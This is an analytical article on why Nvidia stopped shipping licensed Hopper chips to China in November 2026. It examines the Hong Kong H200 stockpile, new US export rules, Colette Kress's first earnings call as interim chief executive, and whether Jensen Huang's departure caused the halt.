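The usual explanation is that Beijing wanted to reduce China's dependence on US technology. Washington had changed the rules on Nvidia's chips repeatedly since 2022, so a company that built its data centers around them could lose its supplier at short notice. Every H200 a Chinese company bought was also a possible lost sale for a domestic chipmaker such as Huawei. This would also explain why officials were willing to allow some H200s for training, where Chinese chips had more trouble competing, but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models (inference).

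Chinese technology companies had different priorities. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report of 6 November, says that the H200 had capabilities that Chinese chips could not yet match, particularly when used with Nvidia's software. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person familiar with the market. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which Washington had not cleared for China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

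ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which were less powerful but complied with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The small number of H200s reaching the mainland is therefore a poor measure of how many companies there wanted.

### The stock in Hong Kong

About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in early November. Beijing had let some H200s in over the previous months, and one person said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Three people said small quantities had also gone in through intermediaries and indirect routes.

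The stock of H200 chips in Hong Kong was far larger than the number Beijing seemed ready to let in. Even if officials had approved all 200,000 chips suggested in July, and all of them had come from that stock, 400,000 would have remained. Nvidia would have had little commercial reason to send more, whoever was running the company.

Reuters did not say who owned the chips. The best clue is an August report by Tom's Hardware that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. That figure is close enough to the later one to suggest that both refer to much the same stock, although Tom's Hardware did not say where the chips were.

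Nvidia's sales figures also suggest that customers had not yet bought most of the 600,000 chips. A company normally records a sale when control of the goods passes to the buyer. If Chinese companies or distributors had bought all of the chips during the third quarter, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of revenue would work out at only $4,000 each. That price is implausibly low, because servers containing the chips were selling for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kessler's testimony also makes large sales before that quarter unlikely.

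The smaller deliveries fit the revenue much better. A year before the Reuters report, an eight-chip server cost roughly $300,000 on the mainland, or $37,500 per chip including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, enough for about six companies to receive 10,000 each. This estimate is rough because Nvidia's contract prices are not public and its direct customers may have paid less. At $25,000 per chip, the same revenue would cover 96,000 chips.

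So Nvidia probably still owned most of the stock, or at least had not recorded it as sold. The tariff casts some doubt on this. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if these chips had travelled legally, they had already been through the United States and someone had paid the 25% tariff. On 600,000 chips with a customs value of $20,000 each, that would be $3 billion, with no refund if Beijing never let the chips in. It would be surprising for Nvidia to pay so much on unsold goods, unless their customs value was much lower. Some of the chips may have belonged to others under contracts that delayed the sale, or the anonymous estimate may be too high.

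### The export rules of 16 November

The day before Kress's earnings call, news organisations reported a new US rule on AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated Sunday 15 November. "Super intelligence" is the department's new name for this class of technology, and the chips are the familiar ones used in AI data centers.

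The rule addresses a gap in the older controls. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned data center in, say, Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent computing time to a Chinese customer, who could use them remotely to train a model. The bureau says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

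*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes from the 132-page text and describes its two main parts. One restricts chip supplies to data centers and is aimed at companies headquartered in "countries of concern". Exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must investigate whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The other requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

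Johnson says the first part applies to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, a group of more than 20 that includes China. In its announcement, the bureau instead emphasises data centers outside the restricted countries. The bureau's description of what was new is probably more accurate, since sending advanced chips to a data center in China already required a licence.

The department issued the text as an "interim final rule", which can take effect before the public can comment. The effective date was 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Companies with pending or continuing sales had 90 days to obtain the new licences, which would give them until about mid-February 2027.

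*The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule the latest sign that the Huang affair was influencing the Trump administration. The affair may well have affected the rule's timing. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the affair, had reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia's chips, and Singapore was one of the five countries added. But the *Journal* also called the rule "long-awaited", and officials are unlikely to have drafted its 132 pages in the week after the first reports about Huang.

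Nothing in the bureau's announcement or Johnson's account suggests that the rule cancelled or suspended H200 licences already granted. Those licences covered exports from the United States to named buyers in China, while the rule was mainly about remote access through other countries. The rule might even have made the H200 more attractive to Chinese companies by making it harder for them to rent better chips abroad.

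The rule is also unlikely to have been the legal cause of the halt, because Kress said on 17 November that shipments had already ended. That was two days before the rule took effect and about three months before the deadline for existing sales. The Commerce Department could have restricted the H200 separately in a private letter to Nvidia, but press accounts of the halt do not mention one.

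## The call of 17 November 2026

### Huang's offer and the board's answer

The new export rule was two days old when Kress faced investors, but Huang's willingness to take his job back was a more immediate problem for her. Hinchliffe reports that a few hours before the call, Huang released a statement saying he had seen calls for his return and would be "honored" to come back. If investors thought Kress might soon be gone, they would give less weight to her answers about Nvidia's long-term plans.

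In his opening remarks, before Kress spoke, Jones told investors, "The board does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO." According to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), which includes an abridged Chinese translation of the call, the board had hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a permanent chief executive and would not rush the choice. Jones also told analysts that neither he nor Kress would discuss the circumstances of Huang's resignation or the investigation.

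Duffy and Towfighi (2026), in *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call*, treated this as a firm refusal, as Barua did. Jones's wording was slightly weaker. The statement described the board's intentions, so it was accurate if the directors had no plan on the day to bring Huang back. It left them free to change their minds, which they did six days later. Nothing public shows whether they were already reconsidering on 17 November. If they were, the statement would look much worse, because investors were trading on it.

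Kress would run Nvidia for as long as the search for a permanent chief executive took. Such searches often last several months at large companies, so analysts had reason to ask her about more than the accounts.

### Kress's opening and the results

"Our ambition will not change," Kress said at the start of the call, and she promised that Nvidia's passion for innovation and its commitments to customers, partners and shareholders would not change either. To support this, she cited Nvidia's product roadmap, supply agreements that run to the end of the decade, and lasting demand. Huang had left all of these in place, so this part of her message described the company she had inherited more than her own plans.

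Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. The Data Center division brought in $107.6 billion of it. Total revenue exceeded both the $109.1 billion or so that analysts had expected, according to Wheatley, and Nvidia's own August forecast of $105.8 billion to $110.1 billion (Fortune, 2026).

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8%, compared with 75.0% in the previous quarter and 73.4% a year earlier. Net income was $65.3 billion, up 105% from a year earlier and above analysts' forecasts, according to CBS News' *Nvidia records strong growth in first earnings report without Jensen Huang* (2026).

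Net income rose only 9% from the previous quarter, while operating income, the profit from the business itself, rose 22%. The gap is probably due to unusually high net income in the second quarter. In August Nvidia reported earnings of $2.46 per share under standard accounting rules but $2.22 on its adjusted measure, which suggests that one-off gains, most likely on investments, had lifted the standard figure. In the third quarter the two measures almost matched, at $2.70 and $2.68. Adjusted earnings per share therefore rose 21%, about as fast as revenue. Wheatley says the adjusted figure excludes the cost of paying staff in shares, but Blackwood points out that Nvidia now includes it.

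Kress said the Vera Rubin platform had brought in nearly $20 billion in revenue in its first quarter of volume shipments. Nvidia's total revenue grew by $19.6 billion over the same period, so sales of everything else were roughly flat. That could easily happen if suppliers were moving capacity to the new product or some customers were waiting for Vera Rubin instead of buying Blackwell. Blackwood notes that Nvidia did not disclose how many Vera Rubin systems it had shipped or their average price.

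Much of Kress's evidence for future demand came from Nvidia's customers. Cloud companies had $2.5 trillion of unfulfilled orders, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. She expected the leading AI laboratories to provide only about 15% of this year's data center revenue, which would make Nvidia less dependent on them than people often assume.

She also told investors that companies were paying more to rent Nvidia's older chips. Some had renewed multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, and rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Kress chose these examples, and she gave only the maximum increase for the Hopper renewals. But rents for a chip two generations old would be unlikely to rise in a glut, and the increases suggest that customers outside China still valued Hopper chips.

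Nvidia planned to file its 10-Q, the detailed quarterly report that US regulators require, in "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). It had traditionally filed the report on the day of its results. Large companies have 40 days from the end of a quarter to file, which gave Nvidia until 4 December.

The investigation may explain the delay, because lawyers have to decide what a 10-Q must disclose about legal risks. Investors heard the news about China without the fuller discussion of risks that a 10-Q contains. If Nvidia filed the report after 23 November, Huang, not Kress, would have to certify it as chief executive.

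### How strong was the forecast?

Nvidia forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%. Analysts had expected about $125.1 billion, so even the bottom of the range was above their estimate. Some investors had doubted that Nvidia would publish a forecast. Gene Munster, co-founder of Deepwater Asset Management, had suggested the day before that it might withhold one because of uncertainty over its leadership and US policy, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026).

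The quarter has an extra week, so weekly revenue would rise only about 4% under the forecast, or between 1% and 7% across the forecast range. These figures are approximate because shipments don't arrive evenly through a quarter, but the extra week, at the end of January, does take in sales that would normally count towards the following quarter.

Nvidia's August forecast, the last under Huang, had a midpoint of about $108 billion, 12% above the previous quarter. Both quarters had thirteen weeks, so the forecast implied that average weekly revenue would also grow 12%, about three times as much as in the first forecast under Kress. A small part of the difference comes from leaving China out of Kress's forecast. Without the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the third quarter, the weekly revenue growth implied by her forecast would be about 6%.

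The rest of the gap may mean little, because third-quarter revenue came in 7% above the midpoint of Nvidia's August forecast. If Nvidia beat the new forecast by the same proportion, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $139.5 billion, and weekly growth would be back at 12%.

Nvidia also forecast a gross margin of 71% to 72%, about three points lower than in the third quarter. The table below compares third-quarter results with the midpoints of Nvidia's forecast, which TechPowerUp reproduces.

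| | Third quarter, reported | Fourth quarter, forecast | Third quarter, per week | Fourth quarter, per week | Weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8bn | $130.0bn | $8.91bn | $9.29bn | +4% |
| Gross profit | $86.7bn | $93.0bn | $6.67bn | $6.64bn | about 0% |
| Operating expenses | $9.2bn | $11.0bn | $0.71bn | $0.79bn | +11% |
| Operating income | $77.5bn | $82.0bn | $5.96bn | $5.85bn | -2% |

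On these figures, Nvidia's weekly operating income would fall slightly even though its sales grew.

Blackwood links the pressure on margins to memory costs and the growing complexity of Nvidia's systems, neither of which has much to do with who runs the company. Nvidia's margin falls if it does not pass on the full increase in memory costs.

Kress described the fourth quarter as the low point for gross margin and expected it to recover to 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, still below the roughly 75% of the past two quarters. Asked about long-term pricing, management expressed confidence in Nvidia's prices but did not rule out changing them in response to competition.

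Operating expenses would rise partly because of the extra week, which alone would take them from $9.2 billion to about $9.9 billion. Eastmoney also mentions costs related to a "transition", which may mean the change of chief executive or the move to new products.

In the boldest part of the guidance, Kress raised expected revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%, after considering whether data centers would be ready, how long demand would last and whether customers could finance their purchases. Including the fourth-quarter forecast, Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue would be roughly $424 billion. Growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $741 billion, some $21 billion more than growth of 70%. This fits Hinchliffe's account of an increase of $20 billion or more.

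To reach $741 billion, Nvidia would have to increase revenue by about 18% in every quarter of fiscal 2028, starting from the weekly rate forecast for the fourth quarter. This is possible, since revenue grew by 18% and 20% in the last two reported quarters, but it is far more than the 4% forecast for the fourth. Either the short-term forecast was very cautious or the long-term one was ambitious. Kress expected a permanent successor to be responsible for most of the long-term forecast.

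### What analysts asked

Analysts could not ask about Huang's conduct, but one asked what Nvidia's message to investors was and how it would retain staff, amid reports that people loyal to Huang were leaving. Kress acknowledged "diverse opinions" among employees but said she believed they were committed to doing their "life's work" at Nvidia. She gave no figures for departures, which would have meant little after only five days.

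She was more emphatic about Nvidia's business partners. "They're all 100% behind us," she said of customers, suppliers and partners, and she mentioned that TSMC leaders had been at Nvidia's offices that week. Kerravala quotes both remarks. The visit suggests that ordinary business was continuing, but it is weak evidence of TSMC's view of Kress, because a supplier has good reason to reassure its largest customers in a crisis.

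The questions about customer financing concerned a larger risk. Some of Nvidia's customers are "neoclouds", newer companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Nvidia guarantees the obligations of some neoclouds, so it may have to pay if they can't. Eastmoney puts these guarantees at $118 billion in total, about 1.8 times Nvidia's third-quarter net income.

Management replied that guarantees for neoclouds take effect only under certain conditions, and that Nvidia would be careful about financing customers and concentrate on land, power and buildings. Nvidia would charge all customers the same prices and allocate scarce chips according to whether a customer had its site and funding ready. These policies address the worry that Nvidia might use cheap financing or discounts to win sales from weak customers, but do less to address the risk of a general downturn, in which Nvidia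 could lose sales and have to honour its guarantees at the same time.

Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At the forecast margin, the products Nvidia expects to sell in the fourth quarter would cost it about $37 billion to make, so the commitments equal more than ten quarters of costs at that pace. They make sense only if sales keep growing quickly. Nvidia made them while Huang was in charge, and they would have limited how much any successor could change the company's plans.

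Another analyst asked about a Democratic Congress, and possibly later a Democratic president, that might want to slow AI down. Kress said Nvidia would keep talking to all parts of the government. She also talked about public opposition to data centers, and thought companies should work together so that communities understood the new jobs and had confidence in the projects. She called this "something to focus on". She expected demand from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, to continue into 2028.

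This was a reasonable answer about local opposition, but it did not address what Nvidia would do if Congress restricted AI development or chip sales. Huang had a close relationship with Trump and considerable influence on US AI policy. Kress had no comparable public relationship with either party. That might have been more of a disadvantage under Trump than under the Democrats, but the call gave investors little basis for judging.

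### The share price

Early reports of the market's reaction differ mainly because they appeared at different times. Oreskovic reported a gain of more than 2% at 4:38 p.m. Eastern time, after Nvidia published its results but before the call began at 5 p.m. Wheatley reported a gain of more than 4% in an article that appeared almost two hours after the call began. If both figures are right, the shares rose further during or after the call, so Kress at least did not frighten investors.

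The gain was small compared with the earlier losses. Oreskovic put the fall over the previous month at more than 36%, and a 4% rise from there would recover only about a fourteenth of the loss. Prices outside normal trading hours are also less reliable because fewer people are trading.

The S&P 500 fell 2.02%, probably on 19 November, two days after the call. The figure comes from a ticker on the page of *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026), which was time-stamped five minutes before New York opened on 20 November and so probably showed the previous day's trading. A market-wide decline of that size would have affected Nvidia whatever investors thought of Kress.

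The much larger jump on Huang's return suggests that investors still saw a great deal of risk in Nvidia after hearing Kress. The jump does not directly measure their confidence in her, because no interim chief executive could have settled Washington's attitude to the company on a conference call.

### How observers judged Kress

Most of the commentary was favourable. Wheatley observed that Kress stuck closely to the numbers for much of the call, and the numbers were good. Hinchliffe thought she sounded nervous at times, which seemed understandable, and noted that she ended with "We've got this." Kress had spoken on Nvidia's earnings calls for years, so presenting the accounts competently was not much of a test. Her vaguest answers were on staff and politics, which were newer subjects for her.

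Kerravala concluded that Nvidia had made a convincing case that it could operate without its founder but had yet to show "who decides where it goes next". Before the call, Munster had similarly expected Nvidia's lead in chips and its unfilled orders to limit the short-term effect of a change in management, but thought the company would have to keep developing products quickly without Huang.

The second half of Kerravala's conclusion seems right, while the first is somewhat generous. He relied on the raised guidance because the results predated Huang's departure. But the fourth-quarter forecast implied much slower weekly growth than the previous one, and nobody could check the fiscal 2028 forecast for over a year. The call did show that Nvidia's finance team could close the books, prepare a forecast and answer questions within a week of losing its chief executive. Decisions such as what to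 build after Feynman, or how much more customer debt to guarantee, would have revealed more about Kress's leadership, but she had not had time to make them.

The fourth-quarter results will not settle the matter either, because Kress was in charge for about 12 of the quarter's 98 days, although Oreskovic's headline called it "the first Jensen-free quarter". Huang ran Nvidia for the first two and a half weeks and returned on 23 November.

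## What Nvidia said about shipments to China

The press reported only brief remarks by Kress about China. She said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data center products there in the third quarter and that its guidance included no further sales of these products. AsiaOne quotes her as saying, "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China."

Nvidia also put the sales figure and the forecast in writing. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) takes the $2.4 billion from the finance chief's written commentary on the results. In the outlook that TechPowerUp reproduces, Nvidia wrote that it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China" but did not mention a stop in shipments.

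The written assumption is broader than the spoken one. Kress talked only about licensed Hopper products, while "Data Center compute" is Nvidia's term for data center processors of any generation, whether or not they need a licence. Chinese companies had also ordered RTX Pro 5500 cards. If Nvidia counts these cards as data center compute, it left them out of the forecast too, although Kress did not say it had stopped shipping them.

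### Earlier forecasts also left out China

Nvidia had used the same sentence about China in August 2026, when Huang was still chief executive and it forecast third-quarter revenue of $108.0 billion. It sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in that quarter.

A year earlier, by contrast, Nvidia left possible sales of the H20, the weaker chip it then sold to China, out of its August 2025 forecast because of "geopolitical issues", Fortune (2025) reported. Kress told investors that H20 revenue could still reach $5 billion in the quarter if those issues eased. But that November she said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized in the quarter", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

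Nvidia forecast no sales from China before both a 2025 quarter with no large orders and a 2026 quarter with $2.4 billion of sales there. The forecast mostly reflects how hard these sales are to predict, and investors could not have used it to tell whether chips were shipping. Kress's only new statement about the present or future was the one about shipments.

That statement changed how investors should read the forecast. Third-quarter revenue beat the midpoint of Nvidia's August forecast by $7.8 billion, and the China sales made up almost a third of that. Without them, revenue would have been $113.4 billion, still above the top of the forecast range. The August forecast left out China, so any sales there would be on top of it. If the halt lasted for the rest of the fourth quarter, Hopper would bring in little or no extra revenue.

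### A stop in shipments is not an exit or a ban

A company can forecast no sales and still ship, as Nvidia did between August and October. It can also stop shipping but still plan to sell, for example while a customer waits for an import permit. A company that leaves a market gives up on future sales there and usually winds down its contracts and stock. Under a legal ban, a government forbids the sales whatever the company wants.

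Kress confirmed only that Nvidia had stopped shipping. The company may have decided to leave the market for these chips, but she didn't announce that. She didn't describe a ban either, and the January rule that allowed the US government to license H200 exports was still in place.

"Shipping" is also different from "selling". Nvidia could stop sending chips and later record a sale if a customer took control of chips that had already arrived. This matters because roughly 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so by that definition the chips had already reached China, and Kress might have meant only that Nvidia would not send more. But businesses ordinarily use "China" to mean the mainland, so she could equally have meant that Nvidia was no longer moving chips there from Hong Kong.

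Several news organisations blurred these distinctions, mostly in their headlines:

- **Tense.** CBS News wrote in its headline that Nvidia "will stop selling" some chips, which sounds like a plan for the future. The article's first sentence, that the company "has stopped shipping" them, is accurate. Caixin also translated Kress into the future tense, as saying that Nvidia "will no longer" ship the products. That turns a description into something closer to a promise.
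- **Products.** Bloomberg's report appeared as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A reader who saw only that headline could think that Nvidia had stopped selling every kind of AI chip to China, but the report itself refers to Hopper.
- **What was new.** Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, had a longer headline on the page itself, which added that Nvidia "excludes sales from outlook". This is true, but Nvidia had done the same in August.
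- **Cause.** The full headline of Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) ends with "as US tightens export curbs". Readers will probably take "as" to mean "because", yet the newspaper's own summary notes that Kress "did not elaborate on the reasons".

The phrase "despite US approval" at least makes clear that Washington had not banned the sales. But it also makes the halt sound like Nvidia's free choice, when the chips needed Beijing's permission too.

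AsiaOne's headline, that Nvidia "stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China", is the closest to what Kress said. The article, by Reuters, goes slightly further and reports that she said there were "no current plans for further shipments". That is a reasonable reading of her remarks about guidance and shipping taken together, but the sentence the article then quotes does not mention plans.

### What Kress left unsaid

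Kress did not give a reason. In November 2025, she had blamed the missing orders on geopolitics and growing competition in China, so her silence in 2026 is a little more notable than if she had never discussed Chinese demand. But nobody was investigating Nvidia's chief executive in 2025, and lawyers would have had much more reason to keep her remarks short this time.

She also did not give the date of the last shipment. Nvidia made some Hopper sales in the quarter that began on 27 July, so the last shipment was probably between then and 17 November. Kress said the guidance for the fourth quarter, which had begun on 26 October, included no licensed Hopper products. The guidance covered the whole quarter and would presumably have included any sales made before the call, which suggests that the last recorded sale came before 26 October.

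But Nvidia's August forecast weakens this inference. It assumed no revenue from China, even though ByteDance and Tencent had already received some H200s. Some of those deliveries may have counted toward the previous quarter. If they didn't, Nvidia left sales it had already made out of the forecast, and it could have done the same in November.

Kerravala quotes Kress as describing the past month as "Business as usual". The phrase doesn't show when H200 shipments to China stopped, because Kress was reassuring investors about the whole company. It is consistent with a halt that had begun before that month or one that Nvidia considered minor.

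Kress also did not say who had decided to stop the shipments, or whether anyone at Nvidia had made such a decision. "We are no longer shipping" would be true if Nvidia's managers had ordered a stop, if customers had stopped taking deliveries, or if American or Chinese officials had withheld a permit.

Kress did not say what would happen to the export licences. Washington had reportedly allowed about ten companies to buy up to 100,000 chips each. Third-quarter revenue is consistent with total sales of fewer than 100,000 chips, so most of the allowance was probably unused. Export licences do not oblige Nvidia to sell, and US licences normally last four years. Unless the government revoked the licences or had set a shorter term, Nvidia could keep them and resume shipments later.

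The halt applied to the H20 as well as the H200, since both are Hopper chips that need a licence for China. It did not necessarily extend to Nvidia's gaming chips, networking equipment or RTX Pro cards. The halt did not affect Blackwell data center chips, which Washington had not cleared for China.

Jones came closest to explaining the halt. According to Deccan Chronicle, he said the board recognised how much "national security dynamics" were changing Nvidia's market. Bloomberg put this remark directly under the headline about the halt, which encourages readers to treat it as the reason.

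Jones may have meant something broader. Nvidia had announced its committee on national security and export controls that morning, and the remark about what the board recognises could equally have been meant to introduce it. "National security dynamics" could also cover US export rules, China's efforts to avoid depending on American chips, or the suspicion surrounding Huang. The remark makes a purely commercial explanation for the halt somewhat less likely, but it does not show which government or event led to it.

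### How much money was involved

The China sales were small for Nvidia. They came to 2.1% of the $115.8 billion in third-quarter revenue that Nvidia reported, and 2.2% of Data Center revenue. They were also smaller than the margin of error on the fourth-quarter forecast:

$130.0 billion × 0.03 = $3.9 billion

At the sales rate Nvidia forecast for the fourth quarter, it would take in $2.4 billion in less than two days, so investors will not be able to tell from total revenue whether the halt lasted.

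At an illustrative $25,000 per chip, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, more than six quarters of China sales at the third-quarter rate. But Nvidia could make those sales only if Beijing let the chips in, and it had shown little sign of doing so.

Nvidia does not appear to have expected a loss on this stock as large as its loss on the H20. When the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, largely because it had chips and supply commitments it no longer expected to use. A charge of the same size would have cut the third-quarter gross margin in 2026 by almost four percentage points. The margin fell by only 0.2 points from the previous quarter, so Nvidia almost certainly did not take a comparable charge for the H200.

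This is only weak evidence that Nvidia thought the halt was temporary. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so that chip had few other buyers, while customers elsewhere were still paying well to use Hopper chips. Nvidia might have expected to sell the H200s in another country, after getting any permission it needed to move them. Nvidia also may not have owned most of them.

### What the SEC filings add

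Nvidia submitted its results to the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 8-K at 4:20 p.m. Eastern time on 17 November, forty minutes before the call. The summary by secwatch.observer lists only two items in the form, one for the results and one for the attached documents. Nvidia did not include the items that companies use to report the early end of a major contract or the need for a large write-down.

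That is consistent with a pause, but Nvidia could have left those items out even if it had given up on the sales. The rules require them only for material events, meaning those important enough to matter to a reasonable investor, and contracts worth about 2% of revenue may not qualify. A company can also wait to disclose some write-downs until its next quarterly report.

Nvidia had until 4 December to file its 10-Q, which is the more natural place for an explanation and also gives more detail on inventory and sales by region. The press accounts of the halt quoted here date from 17 to 19 November and rely on the call and the results documents, so they don't show whether Nvidia explained the halt more fully in the 10-Q.

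### Reactions in China and Washington

The Chinese government's best-known statement from that week was about the new US export rules, not the halt. On Tuesday 17 November, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" to the rules, according to Tao and Chi. The spokesperson accused Washington of straying from what Trump and Xi had agreed. Kress had not yet disclosed anything, as her call began at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, Beijing time.

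Global Times, the state-owned newspaper for which Tao and Chi write, reported that several Chinese technology companies said on Monday that Huang's resignation had not disrupted their operations, citing stable orders. They said this a day before the call, so it shows at most that they did not expect the change of leadership to cause trouble.

Tao and Chi's own article appeared a few hours after the call. They reported the $2.4 billion in sales and the unchanged forecast assumption, but did not mention that shipments had stopped. The experts they interviewed discussed the new US rules and Nvidia's oversight committee instead. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, thought the committee might make Nvidia safer politically but lead to "self-imposed restrictions". A voluntary halt would be one such restriction, although Zhang did not make that connection.

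Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, said that training the largest models still required advanced hardware but that "many inference tasks don't need high-end chips at all". If so, a long halt would mostly hurt Chinese companies that train large models. Xiang also expected Nvidia to face tougher competition in China as developers adapted their software to domestic chips, even if Washington later relaxed its controls. If he is right, a pause would cost Nvidia more than one quarter's sales, because customers who switch may not come back.

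In Washington, public pressure on Nvidia centred on chips that might have reached China illegally. Global Times reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had demanded to know whether Nvidia knowingly facilitated restricted sales. The House committee chairs had already requested a briefing from Huang. Neither was responding to the halt, and ending licensed shipments would not have satisfied either.

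Reuters, in a report published by AsiaOne, said the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement, which it described as negotiated by Washington and Beijing. Those doubts are commercially reasonable, since without shipments the arrangement is of little use to Nvidia or its customers and brings the US Treasury no tariff revenue. But the halt changed nothing legally, so the US government could still license the same chips on the same terms.

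### Did the halt last?

It is unclear whether shipments were still stopped in early December. Kress gave no end date when she described the halt on 17 November, and Huang returned as chief executive six days later. He had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 to China, so he had an interest in resuming sales. But his return did not remove Beijing's import limits, and a new shipment would have drawn close attention while investigators were still examining his conduct.

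If the licences remained valid, Nvidia could have restarted shipments without a public announcement from the US government. Nvidia is next scheduled to report figures in its fourth-quarter results, probably in late February 2027. If it reports no Hopper revenue from China for that quarter, the halt probably lasted at least until the end of January. A small amount would be harder to interpret, because the quarter also includes the three weeks before Kress's call.

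## Did the change of leadership cause the halt?

The change of leadership probably did not cause the shipments to stop. Beijing was holding back most H200s before the first press reports about Huang, and the last shipment may have left before he resigned. The change could more easily explain a later refusal to resume sales, but Nvidia never announced such a refusal, and Huang was back as chief executive six days after Kress disclosed the halt.

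Huang wanted to sell chips to China and lobbied hard for permission. Five days after announcing his resignation, Nvidia said that shipments had ended. That same week, his successors put new emphasis on national security. These facts could suggest that Nvidia dropped its founder's China policy when he left.

### Huang's campaign to sell to China

Huang had long argued that the United States should let Nvidia compete in China. In May 2025 he put the Chinese market at about $50 billion and said that missing it would be a "tremendous loss", according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the market was "a disservice to our country". But he said that American customers should get the best chips first and that Nvidia should compete everywhere else with the rest.

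He also made the case in person, meeting Trump and Republican senators in early December 2025, days before Trump approved H200 sales. Brown (2025) reported that Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that he wanted to "lobby Republicans in secret". Warren returned to the subject after Huang declined to testify at a hearing in June 2026. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* lists a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, a trip to meet Xi and another private dinner with senators.

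Nvidia also committed $25 million to Trump's new White House ballroom in October 2025, two months before the H200 approval. Huang told House investigators under oath on 1 December 2026 that someone from the White House had approached his staff, and that there was "no relationship" between the gift and the chip decision. He also said that Trump had first demanded 50% of the sales, twice the share they settled on. It isn't clear from the dates whether the gift mattered. Trump had another possible motive for the approval, since he had just agreed a trade truce with Xi.

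Huang plainly wanted these sales, but so did others at Nvidia. According to Novaknown, Nvidia's board chose the size of the ballroom gift. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Sources told CBS that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Lutnick, the commerce secretary. CBS still described him as general counsel on 1 December. When Huang resigned, Nvidia lost its best-known advocate for China sales but kept at least one of the people who had lobbied for them.

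Huang might have halted the shipments too. He told CNN in June 2025 that Nvidia would leave China out of its forecasts, Fortune (2025) reported. That October he said "we assume zero for China" and called any sale there a "bonus", according to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*. Briefly's *Is Nvidia Giving Up on China?*, relaying a *Financial Times* investigation, says Nvidia had quietly stopped producing H200s for Chinese customers by April 2026 and was redirecting the manufacturing capacity.

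Huang believed in the Chinese market, but Nvidia stopped making chips for it under his leadership when the two governments made sales too difficult. This is the best evidence that his presence did not guarantee supply. Deliveries began a few months later, but they could have come from chips Nvidia had already made.

### Five days between two announcements

The short gap between the resignation and the halt is probably the weakest evidence that one caused the other, though it is the most striking, because it is only the gap between the two announcements. Nvidia has not published the date of the last shipment. If shipments stopped in, say, early October, a resignation in November can't have been the cause.

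Nvidia's results were due in mid-November whoever was running the company, and the previous set had come out in August. The November call was therefore the first regular occasion to tell investors about a halt that autumn, whether it came as early as September or as late as 13 November.

A rough calculation shows how little the gap proves. The last shipment probably fell between 27 July and 17 November, a period of 114 days, and Kress was in charge for only the last six of them. If the last shipment were equally likely to fall on any day of the period, the chance that it fell in those six days would be:

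6 ÷ 114 ≈ 5%

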